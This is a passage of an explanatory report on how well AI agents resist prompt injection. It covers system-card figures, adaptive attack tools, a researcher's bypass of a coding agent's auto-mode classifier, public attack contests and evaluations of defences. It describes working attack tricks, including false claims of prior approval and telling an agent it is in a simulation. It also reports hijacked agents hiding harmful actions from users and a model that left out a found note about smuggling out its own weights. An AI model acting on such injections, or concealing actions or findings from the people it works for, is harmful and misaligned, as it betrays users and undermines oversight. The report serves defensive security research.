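OpenAI and Google have each described one or two rounds of retraining. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published prompt injection results for a longer series of models in its system cards, the documents it releases with new models to describe their abilities and its own safety tests. For many of these tests, Anthropic reports success rates for both a single attempt and many attempts, which shows how much an attacker gains by persisting.

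Anthropic has changed its tests almost as often as its models, sometimes because the models had stopped failing the old ones. The changes include new attack software, new scenarios and new ways of counting. A rate from one card is comparable mainly with other rates in the same card, because a trend across several cards would combine changes in the models with changes in the tests.

### Opus 4.5 and the first Gray Swan test

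In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* described the model as harder to trick with prompt injection than any other leading model, based on evidence from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an attacker had a 4.7% chance of success with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

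Gray Swan took the attacks from an online arena where thousands of expert red-teamers try to beat leading models, and kept those that had worked on several models. The attackers' goals included leaking confidential information and making unauthorised payments. In the card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic said it was reporting progress and did not claim to have solved the problem. It expected a higher success rate from determined attackers who had time to work on specific weaknesses.

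The 63% figure probably overstates the danger from indirect injections, which are planted in text written by strangers. Gray Swan ran one version of the test with only indirect injections and another that added jailbreaks and direct injections, in which the user is the attacker. Attacks succeeded more often against every model in the combined version. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 gives Opus 4.5 a rate of 16.5% after a hundred attempts on the indirect version. The 63% therefore seems to come from the combined version, although grading errors that Anthropic and Gray Swan corrected in the meantime may explain part of the gap.

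On the corrected indirect test, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 was 14.8% after a hundred attempts, about the same as for Opus 4.5. With extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, the rate rose to 21.7%, although thinking had made earlier Claude models more resistant. Anthropic could not determine why because Gray Swan does not share the scenarios or the model's answers with it, but Anthropic did not see the same pattern in its other tests.

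Mythos Preview, a later model, did much better. In *Prompt Injection Robustness*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of the model's card gives a rate of 4.8% after a hundred attempts. It gives both 0.1% and 0.6% for a single attempt, so that figure is uncertain.

Anthropic's work against prompt injection also appears to have had a side effect. In simulated tests of early versions of Opus 4.5, the model twice left out things it should have told the user. In one case, it did not mention a note it had found from an earlier model about how to smuggle out the model's own weights. After examining the model's internal activity and training data, Anthropic concluded that its measures against prompt injection were the best explanation. A model that learns to ignore suspicious text may also learn not to report it, which would be a problem for anyone relying on agents to report attacks.

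### Coding, screen control and browsing

The Gray Swan attacks are fixed in advance, but Anthropic tests coding and screen control with Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack software. Shade improves its injections through search, reinforcement learning and suggestions from people. In screen control, the agent operates a computer by looking at the display, clicking and typing. Anthropic tests browsing with its own adaptive attacker.

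The table shows results from the card for Opus 4.6, with extended thinking and without safeguards. Each rate for many attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Coding, 1 attempt | Coding, 200 attempts | Screen control, 1 attempt | Screen control, 200 attempts | Browsing, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3% | 70.0% | 41.8% | 92.9% | 54.2% |
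| Opus 4.5 | 0.3% | 10.0% | 28.0% | 78.6% | 18.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.8% | 78.6% | 2.1% |

Opus 4.6 was more vulnerable to injection in screen control than in coding, where the results alone might have suggested it was immune. In screen control, more than one attempt in six succeeded, and a persistent attacker eventually succeeded in nearly four-fifths of the scenarios. The screen-control results also show that progress against casual attackers can fail to carry over to persistent ones. Opus 4.6 resisted a single attempt better than Opus 4.5 did, but after 200 attempts the attack success rate was the same for both models.

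Three months earlier, Opus 4.5 had looked as secure in screen control as Opus 4.6 later did in coding. With extended thinking, it had resisted all 200 attempts in every scenario. Anthropic then asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker, which succeeded against the same model 28.0% of the time on a single attempt. The earlier attacks had failed because the attack software was limited. Anthropic adds that the stronger test exaggerates the danger in some ways, because the agent can always find the injection and the scenarios are simpler than real work.

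Safeguards helped less in screen control than in browsing. In screen control, Anthropic's filters, which scan for injections and alert the model, cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In an earlier browser test that gave the attacker 100 attempts per web page, Anthropic reported that 8.0% of the attacks Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

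Anthropic has also accepted slightly weaker filtering to reduce false alarms. In the card for Opus 4.6, a new set of browser safeguards let attackers through in three of 389 scenarios (0.77%), compared with one (0.26%) for the previous set. The new safeguards raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms in ordinary use.

hugobowne's *Section 8*, another page of the same summary, reports that attacks on Mythos Preview with extended thinking succeeded 0.0% of the time in coding. In screen control, a single attempt succeeded 0.43% of the time, about a fortieth of the rate for Opus 4.6. Attackers succeeded in one of 148 browser scenarios. Given these figures, an optimist in the spring of 2026 could have expected the next few models to make injection a minor problem.

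### Opus 4.8 and Opus 5

Resistance did not rise with every release. The blogger cozypet points out that Anthropic's summary described Opus 4.8 as somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, including prompt injection. Anthropic then described Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, scoring between the two on coding and screen-control safety. The same assessment applied to Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5.

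Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5 (July 2026) allows a better comparison because it reports results for four models on the same tests. The table gives the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. All the models used extended thinking, and only the last column gives results with safeguards.

| Model | Coding, 200 attempts | Screen control, 200 attempts | Browsing, 10 attempts | Browsing with auto mode, 10 attempts |
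|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 23 of 40 | 7 of 14 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 8 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 7 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 13 of 40 | 1 of 14 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 in all three kinds of work. But Mythos 5 failed in more than six times as many browser scenarios as Opus 5, even though Anthropic considers Fable 5, which is closely related to Mythos 5, at least as capable overall as Opus 5. General ability was therefore a poor guide to resistance among these four models, though OpenAI's prediction that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person may still come true.

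The browser results also depend heavily on safeguards. In auto mode, which Anthropic calls its strongest set, probes inspect everything the agent reads and flag text that looks like an injection, while a separate classifier checks each proposed action and blocks dangerous ones. Opus 4.8 failed in 81 scenarios without safeguards and in one with auto mode. Opus 5 without safeguards failed in 11, so adding auto mode to the older model prevented more failures than switching to the newer model alone.

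The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the zero in the last column as its main result. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is good evidence that failures are rare on attacks like these, but it can't show that they never happen. If attackers could beat 2.3% of such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no failures about one time in 20.

Anthropic expects the two parts of auto mode to fail independently, which would make the combination very strong, because one acts on the agent's inputs and the other on its actions. Nasr and colleagues' results give some reason for caution, since the filters they added to a specially trained model mostly failed in the same scenarios as the training did. But those filters all examined incoming text, and a check on actions may well have different weaknesses.

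The probes alone gave less consistent results. In coding, they reduced the number of scenarios in which Opus 5 failed from 13 to four, but Mythos 5 failed in 11 scenarios with probes and eight without. The share of attempts that succeeded against Mythos 5 barely changed, so the increase is probably due to chance. When so few attempts succeed, one or two lucky ones can determine whether a scenario counts as a failure.

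Anthropic changed its method again for the later models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. When a classifier blocks a request in one of Anthropic's products, the product can have Opus 4.8 answer instead. Anthropic included this fallback in the injection tests to match what users encounter. The results therefore apply to a product that uses two models, which makes them harder to compare with earlier tests of a single model.

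### Why Gray Swan's test needed replacing

By mid-2026, several successive Claude releases had scored at or near the best possible result on the older Gray Swan test, so it was no longer useful for comparing them. Anthropic replaced it with a new test that Gray Swan had built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Anthropic and other developers. The new test has 28 scenarios in coding, screen control and the use of other tools. All the attacks are indirect and aim at irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or moving money.

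Contest participants wrote the attacks. The testers removed duplicates and selected 1,130 that worked on many of the target models, averaging about 40 per scenario. The results give the chance that an attacker finds a working attack within 1, 10 or 15 attempts. The new test is meant to distinguish models after fewer attempts than the old one, which showed differences between Claude models mainly at 100 attempts.

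The attack success rate for Opus 5 was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15, down from 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This is good evidence of improvement, since both models faced the same attacks. Few of the attacks from the contest worked on Opus 5, which the attackers had not targeted.

The test is much less informative about an attacker who adapts. The attacks date from the first quarter of 2026, months before Anthropic released Opus 5, and nobody revised them when they failed, so the 15 attempts are 15 existing attacks. Selecting attacks that work on many models also removes any that exploit a weakness specific to one model, which is what an attacker targeting that model would look for.

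Anthropic found many more failures when it tested with Shade, which comes closer to an adaptive attacker. In the coding tests, however, Shade's attacks on Opus 5 came from training against earlier models, while in the screen-control tests Shade optimised its attacks directly against the test scenarios. Previous cards also included a bug bounty in which people attacked the latest model directly, but the Opus 5 bounty was not ready when Anthropic published the card. This gap is important because people easily beat automated search in Nasr and colleagues' contest.

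Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real conditions in other respects, because a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target has set up the agent, and each extra attempt increases the risk of detection. This argument is weaker if the attacker can practise elsewhere first.

### Measured rates compared with the formula

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. Against Opus 4.5, where p was 4.7%, that formula predicts a 38% chance after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The formula also overestimates the success rates in the other tests. In the table, the first rate for the Shade and browser tests is the average over all attempts.

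| Test | Model | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Gray Swan | Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Older Gray Swan | Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Newer Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Newer Gray Swan | Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Browsing | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 9% |
| Shade, coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
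| Shade, screen control | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

Rounding explains only a little of this. Opus 5's 0.2% could be rounded from anything between 0.15% and 0.25%, but even 0.15% would imply 2.2% after 15 attempts.

The last row suggests the main reason. Shade made 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 in screen control, 200 in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the successes had been spread at random, about nine of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one. The average rate of 0.54% therefore combines one scenario where about 7.5% of attempts worked with 13 where none did.

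Browsing shows the same clustering. Attackers succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios, but in those 11, an average of more than four of the ten attempts worked. Once an attack has succeeded in the weak scenarios, repeating it adds little to the average because it keeps failing in the strong ones.

A simple mixture of this kind reproduces the figures for Opus 4.5 quite closely. If 63% of scenarios are vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance of success per attempt, and the rest are immune to every attack in the collection, the expected success rates are 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Because the 63% and 7.5% are derived from the Opus 4.5 rates after one and a hundred attempts, only the rate after ten tests the mixture, and other mixtures would also fit.

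Attacks can also resemble each other. An agent that resists one version of a trick is more likely to resist the next, so 15 variations may give the attacker little more chance of success than one. The published rates do not separate this effect from differences between scenarios.

The shortfall is more reassuring for users as a group than for any one user. In the one weak screen-control scenario, an attacker's 7.5% chance of success per attempt rises to 69% after 15 attempts, as the formula predicts. An attacker who can choose a target would look for someone whose agent does that kind of work. For the developer, clustered failures are easier to address than scattered ones, since fixing one scenario would have removed every failure that Shade found in screen control.

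These results don't show the limit of what a persistent attacker can do. The measured success rates level off partly because the attackers drew on a fixed collection of attacks or kept using one kind of software. The scenarios that look immune were shown to withstand only those attacks. Similarly, Opus 4.5 resisted Shade in screen control until Gray Swan supplied a better version.

### How other developers' models compare

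The newer Gray Swan test also covers models from other companies. The rates below are for 15 attempts. The figure for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder, and the others come from the Opus 5 card.

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
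| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, so an attacker had a better chance with one attempt against Sol than with 15 against Opus 5. From that 3.1%, the formula gives a 38% chance of success within 15 attempts, nearly twice the rate measured for 15 attempts, so Sol's failures seem to cluster too.

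The difference between GPT-5.5 and Sol is too small to count as progress. This is some evidence against OpenAI's claim that using stronger attack software in training has made each release more robust than the last. The software may find attacks that differ from those people write in contests. The training may also have helped mainly against direct injections, for which OpenAI reported the lowest attack success rate.

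Luna did best of the three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's own indirect tests, but it is by far the easiest to fool here. It also did worst in Nakibly and Babo's replay. OpenAI wrote neither set of attacks, so its ranking looks like a product of its own attack software.

The Claude models' rankings also change from test to test. Mythos 5 comes second in this table but failed in most of the browser scenarios. Sonnet 5 has the highest rate of the five Claude models here but had the fewest failures in browsing without safeguards. A business choosing a model for an agent would learn more from a test of the work the agent will do than from an overall ranking.

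The comparison may favour Anthropic's competitors, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested theirs through public services, which may include such safeguards. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro was at a disadvantage because it was a target in the contest that supplied the attacks, so Anthropic says that model's results are not directly comparable. Models closely related to the contest's targets could have a similar disadvantage. Anthropic published the comparison in a document that accompanied a product launch.

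Anthropic's models had also led on the older test. Willison transcribed its November 2025 chart, which gave attack success rates against Gemini 3 Pro of 12.5% for one attempt, 60.7% for ten and 92.0% for a hundred. The rates against GPT-5.1 were 12.6%, 58.2% and 87.8%. In relative terms, the rates for these two models and Opus 4.5 differed much more after one attempt than after a hundred. One attempt was about 2.7 times as likely to succeed against Gemini 3 Pro as against Opus 4.5, while a hundred attempts were about 1.5 times as likely.

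VentureBeat describes a related effect in jailbreaks. The testing company Promptfoo's success rate against GPT-5.2 rose from a baseline of 4.3% to 78.5% in conversations of several turns. VentureBeat adds that OpenAI's system card contained no equivalent figures.

### The August 2026 bypass of Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve individual commands. They agreed 97% of the time, perhaps often without reading them. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that auto mode would make these decisions for most subscribers. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped a plainly dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode stopped 89% of the same commands.

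Anthropic had also adapted auto mode to attacks before making it the default. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted attacks into records of real coding work and showed Anthropic a set that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the files and systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested it on a set of attacks Anthropic had not seen. The new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

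The improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks, which is modest evidence for the optimistic view. But Apollo wrote both sets of attacks, so they may share some tricks.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, another outside company, to test prompt injection. Trajectory made ten attempts in each of 72 scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5 with auto mode on. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was 5.83% with OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode and 19.03% without it.

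Trajectory had optimised the attacks against Opus 4.7, which should, if anything, have made them work better on other Claude models than on Sol. But nobody had adapted them to Opus 5 or auto mode. The test also left out the safeguards built into each company's browser extension, and OpenAI had updated its version of auto mode by the time Anthropic published the results.

Before the end of August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way to make Claude Code run malicious code when using Opus 5 in auto mode. Rehberger put the success rate at 80%, according to Willison (2026) in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Cyber Security News' *Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode Hijacked via Prompt Injection* gives a rate of 60% to 80% in a limited laboratory test and reports that the attack could begin with a simple request to summarise a website.

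In a few runs, the agent noticed that something was wrong and tried to stop the malicious program, but the auto mode classifier, which had allowed the harmful action, blocked the command.

After a reader objected, Willison agreed that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. Instead, the attacker had arranged the agent's surroundings so that an ordinary-looking action caused harm. Rehberger's attack doesn't contradict Trajectory's result of zero, which concerned injected instructions, but it shows that an agent can become very good at refusing strangers' instructions and still be manipulated in other ways.

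A low average success rate can make a model seem safer than it is. The rate in Trajectory's test is an average over attacks written for a different model, but an attacker needs only the best attack available and can reuse it once it works. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success, the chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds is 84%. At 80% per attempt, it is 96%.

An attacker can make most of the failed attempts before involving the victim. Anyone with a subscription can run Claude Code on their own machine and revise an attack there until it works reliably, as the Go researchers did with their private copy of KataGo. The victim would then see only the finished attack, which weakens Anthropic's argument that repeated attempts expose an attacker. Anthropic could still look for signs of this practice in its own records.

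Anthropic reportedly treated the attack as outside what auto mode is meant to prevent. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative" and described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier. It did not expect a classifier to catch a determined attacker who combines individually harmless steps, and said the real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access.

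Anthropic had sounded more confident in its announcement, but warned that auto mode does not eliminate risk and advised users to review important changes to live systems themselves. Willison agrees with Rehberger that isolation is the only safe option for an agent that might attract a serious attacker.

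## Public contests and attackers given many rounds

Public contests record every attempt, including failures that would go unseen if the attacker worked in private, so they show how much attackers gain by persisting. In Gray Swan's online arena, people see how the agent responds to each attempt before they try again. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes a month-long contest there in 2025 that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks, about one in 30, made an agent break one of its rules.

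### A contest with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that covered only indirect prompt injection. Over three weeks, 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios included coding, screen control and the use of other tools. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker tries to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

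In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid this from the user in its reply. Of all attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates exclude hijacks that were visible in the agent's reply. Dziemian and colleagues also report the share of hijacks that passed the check on the reply. The last column of the table divides the rates by that share to estimate how often attackers took control, whether or not the reply showed it.

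| Model | Successful attempts | Hijacks that passed the check on the reply | Estimated share of attempts that hijacked the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% | 16% |

So about one attempt in 50 made Opus 4.5 do what the attacker wanted, roughly four times the published success rate. Some of the remaining hijacks would not have been obvious to the user, because some scenarios also required the agent to give a false explanation. Even an honest reply may come too late if the agent has already sent the files.

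Opus 4.5's failures were concentrated in certain scenarios, as they were in Anthropic's own tests. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on it, or roughly 325 for each of the 37 scenarios in the main results. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, contestants would have beaten it in about 30 scenarios, but they beat it in only 13. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37.

### More attempts kept producing successes

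The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with "no sign of a plateau" (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). Sceptics of adaptation would predict this, but it supports their view less than it appears to because the models stayed the same throughout the contest. The contest did not test whether attacks would have kept succeeding if developers had been able to respond.

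Many successes also reused the same tricks, since the organisers removed only exact duplicates. In 63 nearly identical attacks, one participant told the agent that it was inside a simulation. Together, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. A steady success rate could therefore mean that a few skilled people kept reusing tricks they had already found. If so, training against those tricks might have lowered the rate considerably.

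### Practising on one model to attack another

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, taking up to nine for each model in each scenario, and ran them against all 13 models. 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, while 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a freely downloadable model from Alibaba.

How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had first beaten. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 worked on other weak models 25% to 64% of the time, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

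Practising on a downloaded model is therefore poor preparation for attacking the strongest commercial agents, even though it allows unlimited attempts that no company can see. Practising on the strongest model is more useful. Its developer might notice the failed attempts and close the attacker's account, but the developers of the other models would see only the finished attack, which might have an even chance of working the first time.

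Dziemian and colleagues also argue that an attacker who can defeat the most robust model can probably defeat the others. The evidence for this is thin. Only 44 of the attacks were taken from successes against Opus 4.5, so chance could shift each of their transfer rates by up to about 15 percentage points. The scenarios in which Opus 4.5 failed may also have been easy for attackers against any model. And contestants could reuse on one model what they had seen work on another, which the team acknowledges may have inflated the transfer rates.

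A smaller experiment found a less consistent pattern. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, replayed 62 successful sequences of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A sequence worked again on the same model in 67% of trials and on a different model in 12%. Opus 4.6 had been the hardest of the three to beat, though only slightly harder than GPT-5.4. Yet sequences that had beaten Opus 4.6 worked on Gemini in three of 36 trials, while those that had beaten GPT-5.4 did so in 26 of 36.

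The models' different weaknesses may explain this. In one scenario, a coding assistant has access to a previous user's password. In further tests, Opus 4.6 revealed the password in 30 of 60 battles and Gemini did so in three of 60. Gemini's main weakness was believing false claims of authority. An attack that exploits a strong model's weakness may be of little use against a weaker model that doesn't share it.

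### Attackers with memory and defenders without it

The cloud computing company Lambda, where Jain and colleagues work, ran the AgentBeats Security Arena contest with the University of California, Berkeley in March and April 2026. The 22 teams wrote software to attack and defend agents. Every team had to use gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, so the contest compared the teams' methods rather than their models.

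The final used 21 scenarios that the teams had not seen. In each battle the attacker had up to ten rounds and could see its earlier attempts and the defender's answers, while the defender remembered nothing from earlier rounds. Attackers won 3,439 of 17,584 battles, or about 20%. Among teams whose software ran reliably, the best defender lost 8.5% of its battles and the worst lost 32.2%. The more secure defenders did about as well as the others on ordinary requests, although the teams' software may have changed between the two tests.

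Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes what 1,433 winning attacks had in common. Four basic tricks accounted for 46% of them and worked in 14 of the 21 scenarios. For example, claiming that someone had already approved a request fooled both an agent that handled expenses and one that ordered industrial supplies. Learning to check such claims could therefore protect many kinds of agent. But the other groups of attacks were each concentrated in a single scenario, and about 9% of the winning attacks had a nearly identical version that failed, sometimes with only one word changed.

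Jain and colleagues then used the same 21 scenarios to test Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with each model both attacking and defending. Each model defended in 315 battles. The table shows the share of battles that the attacker had won by each round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
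| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have made all three models look almost immune. The attack success rates were still rising at round 15, where Jain and colleagues stopped to limit computation.

Attackers here won more often than the formula for independent attempts predicts, whereas in Anthropic's tests they won less often. They won three of the 945 battles in the first round. If every later round had offered the same chance, they would have won about 4.7% by round 15, but they won 11.4%. Three successes are too few to estimate the first-round rate reliably, but another experiment shows more directly that attackers learned from their failures. In three scenarios, attackers that could see their previous attempts won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers that also had 15 attempts but couldn't see their earlier ones won none.

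### When both sides remember

Giving the defender no memory is partly realistic, because an agent often starts a new session for each task and may not know that the same stranger tried something similar an hour ago. But a developer could give it that information, and Jain and colleagues tested whether this would help.

Opus 4.6 attacked all three models in three scenarios. It won 31 of 54 battles (57.4%) when the defender started fresh each round, and 17 (31.5%) when the defender could see the earlier rounds. Memory can evidently help a lot, but not against every kind of manipulation, since nearly all the improvement came from a scenario in which the defender extracts tasks from a meeting transcript. The attacker's wins there fell from 13 of 18 to one. They fell only from 13 to 11 in the scenario with the previous user's password, and stayed at five in one about reviewing a research paper.

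Jain and colleagues also tried telling the attacker that the defender would remember. The attacker then won only eight of 54 battles (14.8%) against defenders with memory, but it also won only two of 54 against defenders without memory. The instructions therefore seem to have made the attacker worse, so its low win rate may not mean that memory protects better against an attacker who expects it. An attacker free to choose between the two sets of instructions would have won 57.4% of battles against defenders without memory and 31.5% against those with it.

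*Self-Evolving Defense* tests a defender that carries lessons from one conversation to the next. The tests used adaptive jailbreaks, so the results may not apply to injections. The paper reports that the success rate of one attack fell from 98% to 17.8% and that of another from 50% to 7.8%. In a separate test, attackers succeeded 23.4% of the time against an agent with no defence. That fell to 13.4% when the agent stopped learning after the first 100 harmful requests and to 9.4% when it kept learning while under attack, so most of the benefit came from the early lessons.

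### Nine defences under hundreds of rounds

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker up to 500 rounds, rather than fifteen, with ten attempts in each. The target was a chatbot with three secrets in its standing instructions. The attacker was the chatbot's user, so this was not an indirect injection. After each round, the attack software reworded its best attempts and added some new approaches. Both the attacker and the chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems.

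With no defence, the chatbot revealed everything within the first 25 rounds. The table shows when each of the other eight configurations had a severe leak, which Deep and colleagues define as a score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Revealing all three secrets is enough to reach that score.

| Defence | Round of first severe leak |
|---|---|
| Filters on the user's messages | 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal the secrets | 49 |
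| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the instructions | 277 |
| Check on the chatbot's replies | None in 500 |
| All defences together | None in 500 |
| All defences except the check on replies | None in 500 |

Severe leaks came suddenly after long periods in which almost nothing worked, much as the attacker that beat KataGo made little progress before it found the ring attack. After 25 rounds, the chatbot with security rules at the start and end of its instructions had leaked only a fragment of them. It leaked its secrets after nearly 2,800 attempts, so a developer who tested it for a day might have judged it safe.

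The check on replies was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The number of attacks seems to be an undercount, since they describe three runs of 5,000 against the check alone and three more against all the defences together. Their scoring software searched for exact text just as the check did, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. Neither would have detected a secret that the chatbot revealed in an altered form, a limitation Deep and colleagues acknowledge.

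They conclude that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke. This is true of the defences they tested one at a time, but less clear for their last configuration, which combined all the defences except the check on replies. It let through 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks, and the worst scored 0.1. A single secret would have scored 0.3, so the attacker never obtained a secret. Combining defences worked better here than it did for Nasr and colleagues, though this was only one run against one model.

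A check on replies also needs a list of what to look for. A list works for a password, but it would not stop Marta's assistant from sending her bank statements to the false accountant, because it might be proper to send the same files to the real one.

### What contests exaggerate and what they miss

Contests give attackers advantages they would often lack in real attacks. In the indirect injection contest, participants could fail as often as they liked without losing their accounts. They could see the conversation where their text would be inserted, and they knew which action they had to make the model take. Dziemian and colleagues also asked companies to switch off the filters that normally protect some of the models.

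The threat of a ban would matter most for the models that best resist attacks. If each attempt carried a 1% chance of a permanent ban, then at the contest's success rates an attacker would have about a 33% chance of ever succeeding against Opus 4.5 and about an 89% chance against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The email challenge that Willison wrote about offered attackers much less help. Its organiser, Fernando Irarrázaval, explains in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026) that the agent did not answer every email, partly because of the cost. After about 500 emails, the agent recorded in its notes that it was probably the target of a coordinated security exercise, and it began to skip messages that looked like attacks. Irarrázaval warned in the rules, which he posted under the name cucho (2026), that anyone who sent automated emails in bulk would face limits or a ban.

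None of the 6,000 emails worked, although about 30 would have at the 0.5% success rate that contestants achieved against Opus 4.5. The lack of feedback and the newer model, Opus 4.6, may each explain some of the difference. The choice of a single goal may too, since Opus 4.5 had resisted every attempt in 24 of the 37 contest scenarios. Irarrázaval thinks an attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once.

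The indirect injection contest did not test that kind of patience either, since the attacker supplied one piece of text and the agent had one turn to act on it. Contestants also had little at stake, with a prize pool of less than $5 per successful attack. In the larger 2025 contest, Gray Swan shared $171,800 among 161 winners, an average of about $1,070 each. A criminal who could empty a company's bank account would have reason to work much harder, and someone who already had a reliable attack might prefer to keep it secret.

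Newer contests may correct some of this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a three-week challenge with large prizes in which people attack agents set up the way companies deploy them.

### Whether people are running out of attacks

In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the 2025 contest, Zou said that some recent models were making "incredible progress" and that he was generally hopeful. Later results support him. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that attacks from Gray Swan's contests now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They suggest that human red teaming may be close to the limit of what it can find. But as in Anthropic's comparison of models, people had written these attacks for other targets.

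Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an automated attacker to find attacks that human contestants might miss. Several teams of AI agents search for injections in parallel. The agents share notes within their team, read summaries of other teams' notes and can see the best attempts so far. The system can also store successful methods for later searches. It therefore retains far more information than a person working alone.

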